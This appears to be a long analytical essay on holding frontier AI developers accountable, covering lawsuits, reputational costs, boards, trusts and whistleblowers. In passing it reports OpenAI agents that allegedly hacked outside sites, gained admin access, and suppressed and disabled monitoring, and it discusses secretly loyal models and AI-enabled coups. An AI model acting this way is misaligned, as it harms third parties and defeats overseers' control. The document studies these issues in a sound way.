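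The injunction probably matters most because it would set requirements for OpenAI before its next experiment, rather than penalize it afterward as a fine would. To enforce the injunction, a judge, or someone the judge trusts, would have to understand what makes a testing environment secure and notice when OpenAI's falls short.

Proof may be the state's biggest difficulty. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If true, this shows how a powerful actor can lower its chance of punishment by controlling the evidence. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, though SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers.

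OpenAI disputes this account. It says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, will continue to do so, and has published detailed technical and independent reports. Its complaint about being singled out has some factual basis. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Other companies' failures are no legal defence, but they affect deterrence. Because the lawsuit draws partly on incidents that OpenAI chose to disclose, a rival could conclude that the safest course is to disclose less.

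California also had reasons not to sue. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. An executive who assumed California would never risk that income should now raise her estimate of p.

Other states are also pursuing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter saying that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. At least eight states had already sued over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In one of those suits, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. That would address the problem of a company paying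 for decisions its executive made, though the case isn't about the control of experimental models.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Deception law is old and general, and a regulator can use it without any statute on AI. It works roughly as follows:

1. A company makes a specific public claim about its safety practices, such as "we monitor every test of a dangerous model".
2. The claim concerns something that matters to customers, for example when they decide whether to trust the company with their data.
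3. Investigators obtain internal records and find that the company's practice was different.
4. The regulator argues that the claim was likely to mislead people. Under California's Unfair Competition Law it need not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.
5. A court orders the company to stop, and may add penalties or make it return money.

The company did not have to make the claim, but once it has, the claim works like a binding commitment. The older law is stricter about intent than SB 53, which excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

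The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can use the same argument nationwide, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces heavy penalties only if it violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. Seven years is a long time in AI development, and a penalty that distant would do little to deter an executive deciding whether to release a model this month.

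The FTC may soon have more promises to enforce. In September 2026 leading developers signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, promising strong internal controls, an internal team to implement them, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise the arrangement. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, points out that the FTC could punish a company that breaks these promises because they are public. But it also asks who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and what happens to a new developer that never signed. Without answers, a company can't tell what would count as a breach, and officials have wide discretion over whom to punish.

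An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, and can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. That power would be useful against the kind of stonewalling that California alleges, but the Commission doesn't have to announce its requests, so outsiders may not know when it makes one.

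None of these routes appears to have produced a fine against a frontier developer for unsafe development by mid-November 2026. RAISE was not yet in force, and the Commission had held its power to fine for only three and a half months. Coverage of the California lawsuit mentions no earlier penalty under SB 53.

### The incentive to promise less

If the law punishes developers only for breaking promises, vague promises carry the least legal risk. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for loss of control before release but skips the test once, while another promises to "consider loss of control where appropriate" and never tests. A regulator would have a good deception case against the first developer and almost none against the second, even though the second is more dangerous.

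SB 53 has the same weakness. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini and her co-author that it is "totally up to [developers] to choose what the rules are". A developer must address each topic in the statute but can commit to little on any of them. It may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory that companies promise less when their promises become enforceable. But its chief scientist blamed competition, and the company might have dropped the pledge regardless of the law.

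Some pressures instead encourage developers to make safety promises. Customers and recruits may avoid a developer that promises nothing, and a framework that is obviously weaker than a rival's invites criticism. The law can also impose duties that don't depend on promises. California's nuisance claim would apply equally to a developer that had made no statements about safety, and the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them whatever they have promised. Mandatory audits would be another such duty. Without some minimum of this kind, each successful deception case gives developers a reason to promise less in their next framework.

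### What changed before anyone paid a penalty

OpenAI changed its conduct a good deal in 2026 without having paid a fine for unsafe development. After the July attack, it said it was tightening its controls on agents, isolating its testing environments more thoroughly, and investing significantly more to intervene faster when models misbehaved. It also paused some of its training.

The law may have contributed to these changes, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of other events that summer. OpenAI had just been embarrassed in front of its customers. According to California, OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical company systems, which any company would want to prevent for its own sake. Some of its staff were probably alarmed. The company called the attack a "warning shot", and its leaders may have believed that.

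The timing doesn't show whether the law prompted the new safeguards either. OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 before the state served its subpoena, and SB 53 didn't cover the attack, so it is an unlikely cause of them. But OpenAI's lawyers could easily have foreseen a suit under the older laws. Olken could measure the effect of audits in Indonesia because he had left some villages out for comparison. Every frontier developer faced the threat of state lawsuits in the summer of 2026, so there is no similar comparison for OpenAI.

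It's also unclear how well the new safeguards work. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure may mean that OpenAI is looking harder for such problems than before, that its controls are still failing, or both.

The law can more plausibly be credited with two smaller changes. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework because SB 53 required one, though the Midas Project's allegation suggests that the document had little effect on how the company presented its next three models. NPR reports that the investigation also led OpenAI to admit to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The public learned that number because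 a state official had the power to ask for it, and he obtained it before any court had decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

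## Does the fear of losing reputation restrain a company?

A reputational sanction needs no statute, prosecutor or judge, so it can punish a company that has broken no law. But it depends on many separate people deciding to act. They have to learn what the company did and care about it. They also need something the company wants, such as money or labour, and somewhere else to take it. If any of these conditions fails, bad publicity does little more than embarrass the company.

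All four held in early 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified projects hours after the US defence secretary said he would blacklist Anthropic. The deal made headlines, many users hated it, and they could delete ChatGPT in seconds and install Claude, Anthropic's rival chatbot. Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI* cites data from Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm, showing that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% the day after the announcement. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. Altman defended the deal but conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

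These figures cover one weekend and leave out the normal number of uninstalls, so the lasting loss may have been small. The claim that 2.5 million people had pledged to boycott ChatGPT comes from the campaign's own website. Anthropic's refusal drew some of OpenAI's users to it, but the government punished Anthropic for the same refusal.

### Companies that deceive their investors

Stock markets give a better measure of what a lost reputation costs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought over false company accounts between 1978 and 2002. On each day that news of a case came out, they measured how far the company's share price moved beyond what they would have expected without the news. For the 384 companies with enough data, these losses averaged 38% of market value.

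Part of that loss is a correction of the company's inflated value, not damage to its reputation. In the study's example, a company owns assets of $100 but reports $110. Investors value it at 1.5 times its reported assets, or $165, instead of $150. The extra $15 disappears once the truth is out, whatever anyone thinks of the managers. Karpoff and his co-authors estimated this correction from the assets that each company later wrote off. They subtracted it from the total loss, along with fines and lawsuit settlements, and counted the rest as lost reputation.

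| Part of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share of the loss | Loss per $1 of false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the share price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Fines and lawsuit settlements | $13.6 billion | 8.9% | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |

The reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal one. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, and the median fine was $890,000.

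Because this method treats reputational loss as the remainder, the figure includes every cost that was not measured separately. The time managers lose to an investigation and the cost of new controls were included deliberately, though many people would not call them reputation. The main result is still fairly robust. Even if the companies had spent as much on lawyers as on all their fines and settlements, the remainder would be more than 6.5 times the legal penalties.

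It is harder to say how much fraud these losses prevented. The study measures the punishment of companies that got caught, and the prospect of that punishment had evidently not stopped them. Most of the loss also fell on shareholders. Karpoff and colleagues cite some research that found little damage to directors' reputations, but also a study that found outside directors lost seats on other boards.

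The fear of losing reputation can also encourage concealment, because the losses come when possible misconduct is revealed. Shares fell by about 25% on the news that first triggered an investigation, and by another 9.6% when the authorities announced one. A manager who fears such a fall has good reason to keep honest accounts, but once the accounts are false, she has equally good reason to hide the fact.

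### Companies that harm outsiders

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69% on average. In cases that reached the press before a settlement, about 20.5% of the loss could be attributed to reputation, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors reacted to the size of the eventual fine or damages award, and the type of harm made no clear difference.

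Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value, so the law had become a weaker deterrent, and reputation had not made up the difference.

Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell after news of environmentally harmful behaviour, and *Reputational Risk* (2026) links a poor environmental reputation to a higher risk of share price crashes among US companies between 2007 and 2021. Neither finding contradicts the earlier studies, because a share price can fall simply when investors expect a fine. Only comparing the fall with the actual penalties can show whether the company lost anything else.

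Karpoff and colleagues give the most likely explanation for the contrast, which is that polluters' victims usually do no business with them. A lender whom a company has deceived will charge more for the next loan, but a family living downstream of its factory has no loan or contract to withdraw, and the company's customers still get the product they paid for. Earlier research on false advertising, product recalls and air disasters fits this explanation. It found substantial reputational losses in these cases, where the customers themselves were deceived or put in danger. Wehrly, who worked on both pollution studies, concludes that legal penalties have a more important role when reputational ones are small.

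### Who gets hurt when an AI system fails

A developer can expect to lose business when its AI harms customers, for example by leaking a client's files or giving dangerous medical advice. But the harm from catastrophic risks, like the harm from pollution, would mostly fall on people who aren't customers. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, nearly all the victims will be people who never paid the developer, and the customers may have benefited from whatever shortcut made the model cheaper or available sooner.

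The July 2026 attack also mainly affected outsiders, while ChatGPT kept working for its subscribers. In September, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" of possible harm from its models, according to the AI critic Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*. Some of the websites involved belonged to governments and universities.

Other technology companies did not obviously shun OpenAI either. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that in the week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, dozens of them formed a coalition, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, to build open-source tools for cyber defence. That week, many of the same companies also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed the letter after it came out.

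Still, an attack on a stranger can frighten customers who think they might be next. A bank that lets OpenAI's agents into its systems has reason to ask whether they will stay within their limits. Another customer might see the same attack as proof that the models are exceptionally capable, and buy more. The pollution studies can't show which reaction is more common, because buyers learn little about a chemical's quality from a spill.

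### Public grades for safety

Most customers cannot judge a developer's safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to solve this with its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index grades developers twice a year, with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure".

For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, using their own weights for the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

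| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

If the grades put much pressure on companies, we would expect those with poor marks to improve. Of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, four fell, three stayed the same and only Meta rose. The lower grades don't prove that conduct got worse, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. The companies might also have done less without the index.

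The grades have other weaknesses as a guide for customers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim. Its indicators also partly measure support for its own work and for a particular policy, because they count whether a company answers its survey and whether it endorses a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. xAI stopped answering the survey in 2026, so a company with bad marks can respond by revealing less.

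The panel used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its testing. The report also urged OpenAI to evaluate the dangers of using models internally before deploying them widely within the company. A buyer who looked only at the grades would have missed that advice.

### OpenAI's business after the attack

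OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange in July 2026, so nobody can apply Karpoff's method to the attack. Reported revenue is a much cruder guide. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, three weeks after its admission, and its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. The later figure comes from unnamed sources cited by Axios and may not measure quite the same thing as the earlier one.

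Even if both figures are right, a rise in revenue does not show that OpenAI kept all its customers. Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue loses customers worth $2 billion over a scandal and gains $20 billion from new ones. Its revenue will still rise to $58 billion. Some large customers who want to leave may also be unable to do so within two months because their contracts run for a year or more. Measuring how many customers left because of the attack would require cancellation figures, like the app data from the Pentagon dispute, and an estimate of how many would have left without it.

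The reported growth makes a collapse in demand unlikely. An executive at a rival company who saw those figures would probably conclude that a developer can keep its market after a serious attack on outsiders.

### When reputation outweighs a fine

Reputation could still restrain AI developers more than fines do, if only because American fines for them are so small. Even if customers cared only a little about safety, their reaction could cost a company more than a fine under California's SB 53. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that lost 1% of its sales would give up $200 million in a year, which is 200 times the law's maximum penalty for a single violation.

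A company preparing to sell shares has even more at stake. If investors value a developer at $1 trillion and a scandal lowers this by 10% just before the sale, the existing owners lose $100 billion on paper. Those owners usually include the executives who decide when to release a model. These executives would bear part of the loss themselves, whereas they can leave ordinary fines to other shareholders.

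The study of false accounts offers some support for this view. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses among companies that spent money on research and those that carried more debt. The evidence was weaker for companies with many intangible assets. All three kinds of company depend on trust, because their customers and lenders can't write every promise into a contract. Frontier developers spend heavily on research and sell a product whose safety few buyers can inspect.

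But those companies had lied to investors, and a developer that endangers strangers may not have. If a developer assures buyers of its shares that it keeps dangerous experiments under control, and it doesn't, the buyers are victims as well. Markets have punished that kind of deception severely, though only after it came to light.

Business customers are probably more demanding than the public. They have security staff who read incident reports, and one large client can take away as much revenue as many subscribers. They are weakest on the fourth condition, having a better supplier to switch to. The highest grade in the safety index is a C+, and both Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own systems. A client that leaves OpenAI over the July attack may move to a supplier with a similar record.

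Researchers meet all four conditions more easily. Few people can train a frontier model, rivals compete to hire them, and a company that loses enough of them may lose its technical lead. Researchers may also learn of a dangerous decision while the company can still reverse it, whereas customers and investors usually hear about it only after something has gone wrong.

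## Can boards, auditors and employees stop a leader?

A researcher who spots a dangerous decision in time still has to find someone who can reverse it. In most companies that is the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss her. But to restrain her in practice, a board needs more than the legal right to dismiss her. It needs:

- its own information, because executives choose what to tell it;
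- formal power to block a decision or remove whoever made it;
- members whom the leader cannot replace; and
- support from the people who must carry out its decision.

A board needs both information and power to restrain a leader. Directors who can stop a release won't do so if nobody shows them the worrying test. Auditors may see the test, but they usually can't stop the release and often depend on the company for their fees. They therefore restrain a leader mainly by informing a board or regulator that can act.

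### Mayors who could not run again

Brazil's audit lottery also provides evidence that the prospect of removal restrains people. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so voters can punish a first-term mayor at the next election but not a second-term one. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the auditors' reports to compare the two groups and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% fewer resources.

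First-term and second-term mayors differ in other ways, since a second-term mayor has had longer to learn how to steal and has already won re-election. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared second-term mayors with only the first-term mayors who later won re-election, and the difference in corruption remained. It was larger where the courts were less likely to punish corruption. The threat of removal seems to matter most when legal sanctions are weak, as they are for American AI developers.

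Voters, however, can remove a mayor with almost no harm to themselves or disruption to the town's government, while a board that dismisses the head of an AI company can't be sure the change will go as smoothly.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors owed their first duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who also lost his board seat.

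The four had reason to worry about how well they were informed. Helen Toner, one of them, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner then found it had approved only one.

The board had the formal power it needed to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events, concluded that the board had "broad discretion" to do so (Fortune, 2024). Altman also could not replace the four directors while they stayed united.

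OpenAI's directors lacked support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Publicly, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, heard the news shortly after Altman did, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

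Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Good Morning America reports that Altman was back as chief executive four days after his removal. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

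The staff had imposed an institutional sanction on the board, which was supposed to oversee Altman. Many employees were probably loyal to him or thought the board reckless. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale.

People still disagree about what the episode shows. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, MacLellan (2023) blamed the board's conduct. WilmerHale's findings partly support her. The firm concluded that the directors didn't realise the dismissal would "destabilize" the company and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. On this view, a board that had prepared its case and warned key people might have succeeded.

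A more pessimistic reading is that preparation would not have helped much. Every extra person the directors consulted might have told Altman, who could then have rallied his supporters before the vote. Microsoft could still have offered the staff jobs, and the board had nothing comparable to offer them for staying.

Others think the dismissal was a mistake that the staff corrected. WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal, found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But a committee of the new board commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only the summary. If a board can't trust what its chief executive tells it, it can't rely on what he says about a safety test, so the dispute bears on safety even if no concern about a particular product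 caused it.

The pessimistic reading seems too strong on this evidence, because the board never gave the staff specific reasons. Proof that an executive had hidden a dangerous result might have kept more staff on the board's side, but only if it mattered more to them than the value of their shares.

### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI later proposed to take the business out of the nonprofit's control. It changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

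The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the foundation's board sole power to appoint the company's directors, and power to remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

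The committee is also better informed than the board of 2023 appears to have been. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything its directors receive. That doesn't help if executives withhold information from the directors too. But the foundation can also request access to the company's research, models and employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the foundation's board decides if it and the company disagree about what is reasonable.

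The power to halt a release may come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security. That right might cover such tests, but the memorandum leaves the details to another contract.

Independence is the weaker part of the arrangement. Delaware required only that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. On a foundation board of eight, six people could therefore sit on both boards, and voting to remove the company's directors would mean voting to remove themselves. The memorandum requires annual training, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, to remind these people that their duty is to the mission.

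Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, was a little more hopeful and saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases.

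Under these conditions, the staff could still leave with a dismissed chief executive, as they threatened to do in 2023. The foundation owns a large stake in the company, so a mass departure would destroy much of the foundation's wealth.

The main change since 2023 is that a leader who defeats the board must still deal with the states. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its own rights. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its two claims were unfair competition and public nuisance, and the memorandum has yet to be tested in court.

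### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gives a separate trust the power to choose directors. It designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust with five members who have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that, in the original plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

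The trust now has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. In early October 2026, however, one of those four seats was empty, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have one in a vote on removing him, but a tied vote would leave him in his job anyway.

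Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing proposes five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe who gets which votes.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including elections for the other directors |
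| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none |

The trustees can dismiss Amodei only indirectly, by choosing directors willing to do it and replacing any who refuse. This is slower than dismissing him directly, but it is still a real power, and public investors can't take it away by buying shares.

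Anthropic's founders could perhaps overrule the company's trust if enough employees joined them, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to defeat their board, whereas Anthropic's could help overrule the trust by voting. This might protect the company from foolish trustees, but it also makes the trust weakest against a popular founder, the kind of leader most likely to need an independent check.

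Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so Amodei can't simply appoint friends. But in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) criticise the trustees' one-year terms and the trust's "near-total opacity", noting that its governing agreement was not public. According to loops, Anthropic does have to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

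The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so it may restrain their successors better than it restrains them. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees have had no public fight with the founders comparable to November 2023, so outsiders don't know whether they would use their powers against a determined chief executive.

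### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a much longer public record. Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

That is a good record for a body that depends on Meta's money. Yoshino and Lemos argue that such bodies need funding the company can't withdraw, and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. They also want these bodies to publish every decision with reasons, which neither the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust has to do.

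But Meta usually gives up little by obeying its Oversight Board. Restoring one video costs the company almost nothing and requires no sacrifice from its engineers, while halting a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars. The board can't dismiss Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, or veto his larger decisions. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, the board could only comment.

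Meta's Oversight Board depends on the company for facts. In 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts special treatment. A body overseeing an AI company would face the same problem with test results, which are harder to understand and which the company would have more reason to hide.

### Executives as insiders

Companies guard against "insider threats", meaning employees who might steal a model or tamper with it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that executives face weaker safeguards than ordinary insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls. They can pass off unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal review meant to catch them.

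Banerjee and Aarne are especially worried about "secret loyalties". An executive could have a model trained to advance her own interests wherever it is used, without its users knowing. An engineer who tried this alone would have to get past her managers, but a chief executive could tell them the work was secret for good reason.

Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as evidence. These cases show that leaders can corrupt a company's internal checks, but not how often, since companies where the checks worked rarely become famous. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that junior staff who work directly on training have hands-on access and attract less attention than executives. Requiring two people to approve sensitive changes would help against both groups, provided the chief executive can't choose or overrule the second person.

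### Whistleblowers, resignations and letters

At Theranos, which sold unreliable blood tests, junior employees helped expose the fraud by going to a regulator and a journalist. An employee who does the same at an AI company needs some protection from losing her job.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

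The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor, or an engineer on another team who discovers a problem. It doesn't protect telling a journalist, and the high threshold for "catastrophic" excludes many warnings about smaller failures. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities, but a dangerous experiment may be legal.

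When a company lists on the stock market, its staff gain federal protection for reporting that it is deceiving shareholders, which may soon matter at Anthropic. But a court can compensate a whistleblower only after she has lost her job, and it can't make rival developers willing to hire her.

Employees have sometimes had to risk their own money to speak freely. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

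Resigning in protest draws attention to a problem, but it also removes the people most likely to object next time. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about safety and 15 of them leave, the share of researchers who are worried falls from 20% to about 6%. Those who leave may also start a competitor. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and the company they started after leaving eventually became another frontier developer.

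In July 2026 employees tried a less drastic method, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". People who sign a letter keep their jobs and can keep objecting from inside the company. But a letter imposes no loss unless the signatories are prepared to stop work, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023, when another employer was ready to hire them.

Dario Amodei used similar language in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The letter may not have caused either step, because the summer's hacking incidents gave executives other reasons to act.

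### When a leader needs fewer people

All these forms of pressure depend on the company needing its staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint by doing work that has always required other people's cooperation. The same argument applies to soldiers and officials.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and needs 500 of them to train its next model. If 600 refuse, the project stops. Once AI does most of the work and the company needs only 50 people, the project can go ahead even if 900 refuse. The leader can also pick the 50 for their loyalty. Fewer people would then know what the company was doing, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

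Anthropic doesn't seem close to that point. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and thezvi calculates that each supported more than $6.6 million in annual revenue, so a walkout by key staff would be very expensive. But he also describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", with AI systems increasingly building their own successors. If the plan succeeds, employees will lose bargaining power as the models become more dangerous.

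AI systems might replace part of the lost check by refusing harmful orders or reporting them to the board. But the board could not rely on this if the executive it was checking also controlled how those systems were trained. The executive could train the refusals out, or add the secret loyalties that Banerjee and Aarne fear, and there might be no engineer left to notice.

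## Do personal values hold once a person has power?

If an executive can train an AI system not to report her, and no engineer is left to notice, her own values may be the only thing restraining her. Values don't depend on a regulator whose budget lobbyists could cut, and they can cover situations that the people writing the rules didn't foresee. The state believes SB 53 doesn't require reporting an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but an executive who cared about the law's purpose would report it anyway.

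But outsiders can't see a person's commitments, which may rest on a mistaken view of the danger and are lost when that person leaves. Power might even change an executive's values after she gets the job, when it's too late for vetting to screen her out.

### Choosing good people or threatening bad ones

Fearon's 1999 chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* had already popularised the distinction Mansbridge draws between selecting good politicians and punishing bad ones. Selection does more than punishment when candidates differ and their conduct is hard to observe.

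Suppose an official who works hard gets a good result 60% of the time, and one who shirks gets a good result 40% of the time. If voters dismiss officials after bad results, working hard raises an official's chance of staying by only 20 percentage points, which may not be worth the effort. A committed official works hard anyway, so voters gain more by choosing committed officials than by threatening the others with dismissal. If the figures were 95% and 5%, the threat would be much stronger and the choice of person would matter less.

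Punishment and selection can also conflict. A voter who looks ahead will keep an incumbent with a bad record if the alternatives seem worse, and an incumbent who knows this has little to fear. Some readers have taken Fearon to mean that elections cannot both punish and select. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (*A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, 2019) reply that the conflict disappears if only some politicians need the threat of dismissal to perform well. A bad record then suggests that the incumbent is one of them, so dismissing him is both the punishment and the better choice.

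Aruoba and his co-authors estimated the size of both effects for US governors limited to two terms, using approval ratings to measure performance. They concluded that 52% of governors would work hard without any threat. The prospect of re-election made 27% of the others work hard in their first term, raising the total share who did by 13 percentage points. Allowing a second term improved voters' welfare by 4.2%, and about two thirds of that gain came from governors working harder to win re-election.

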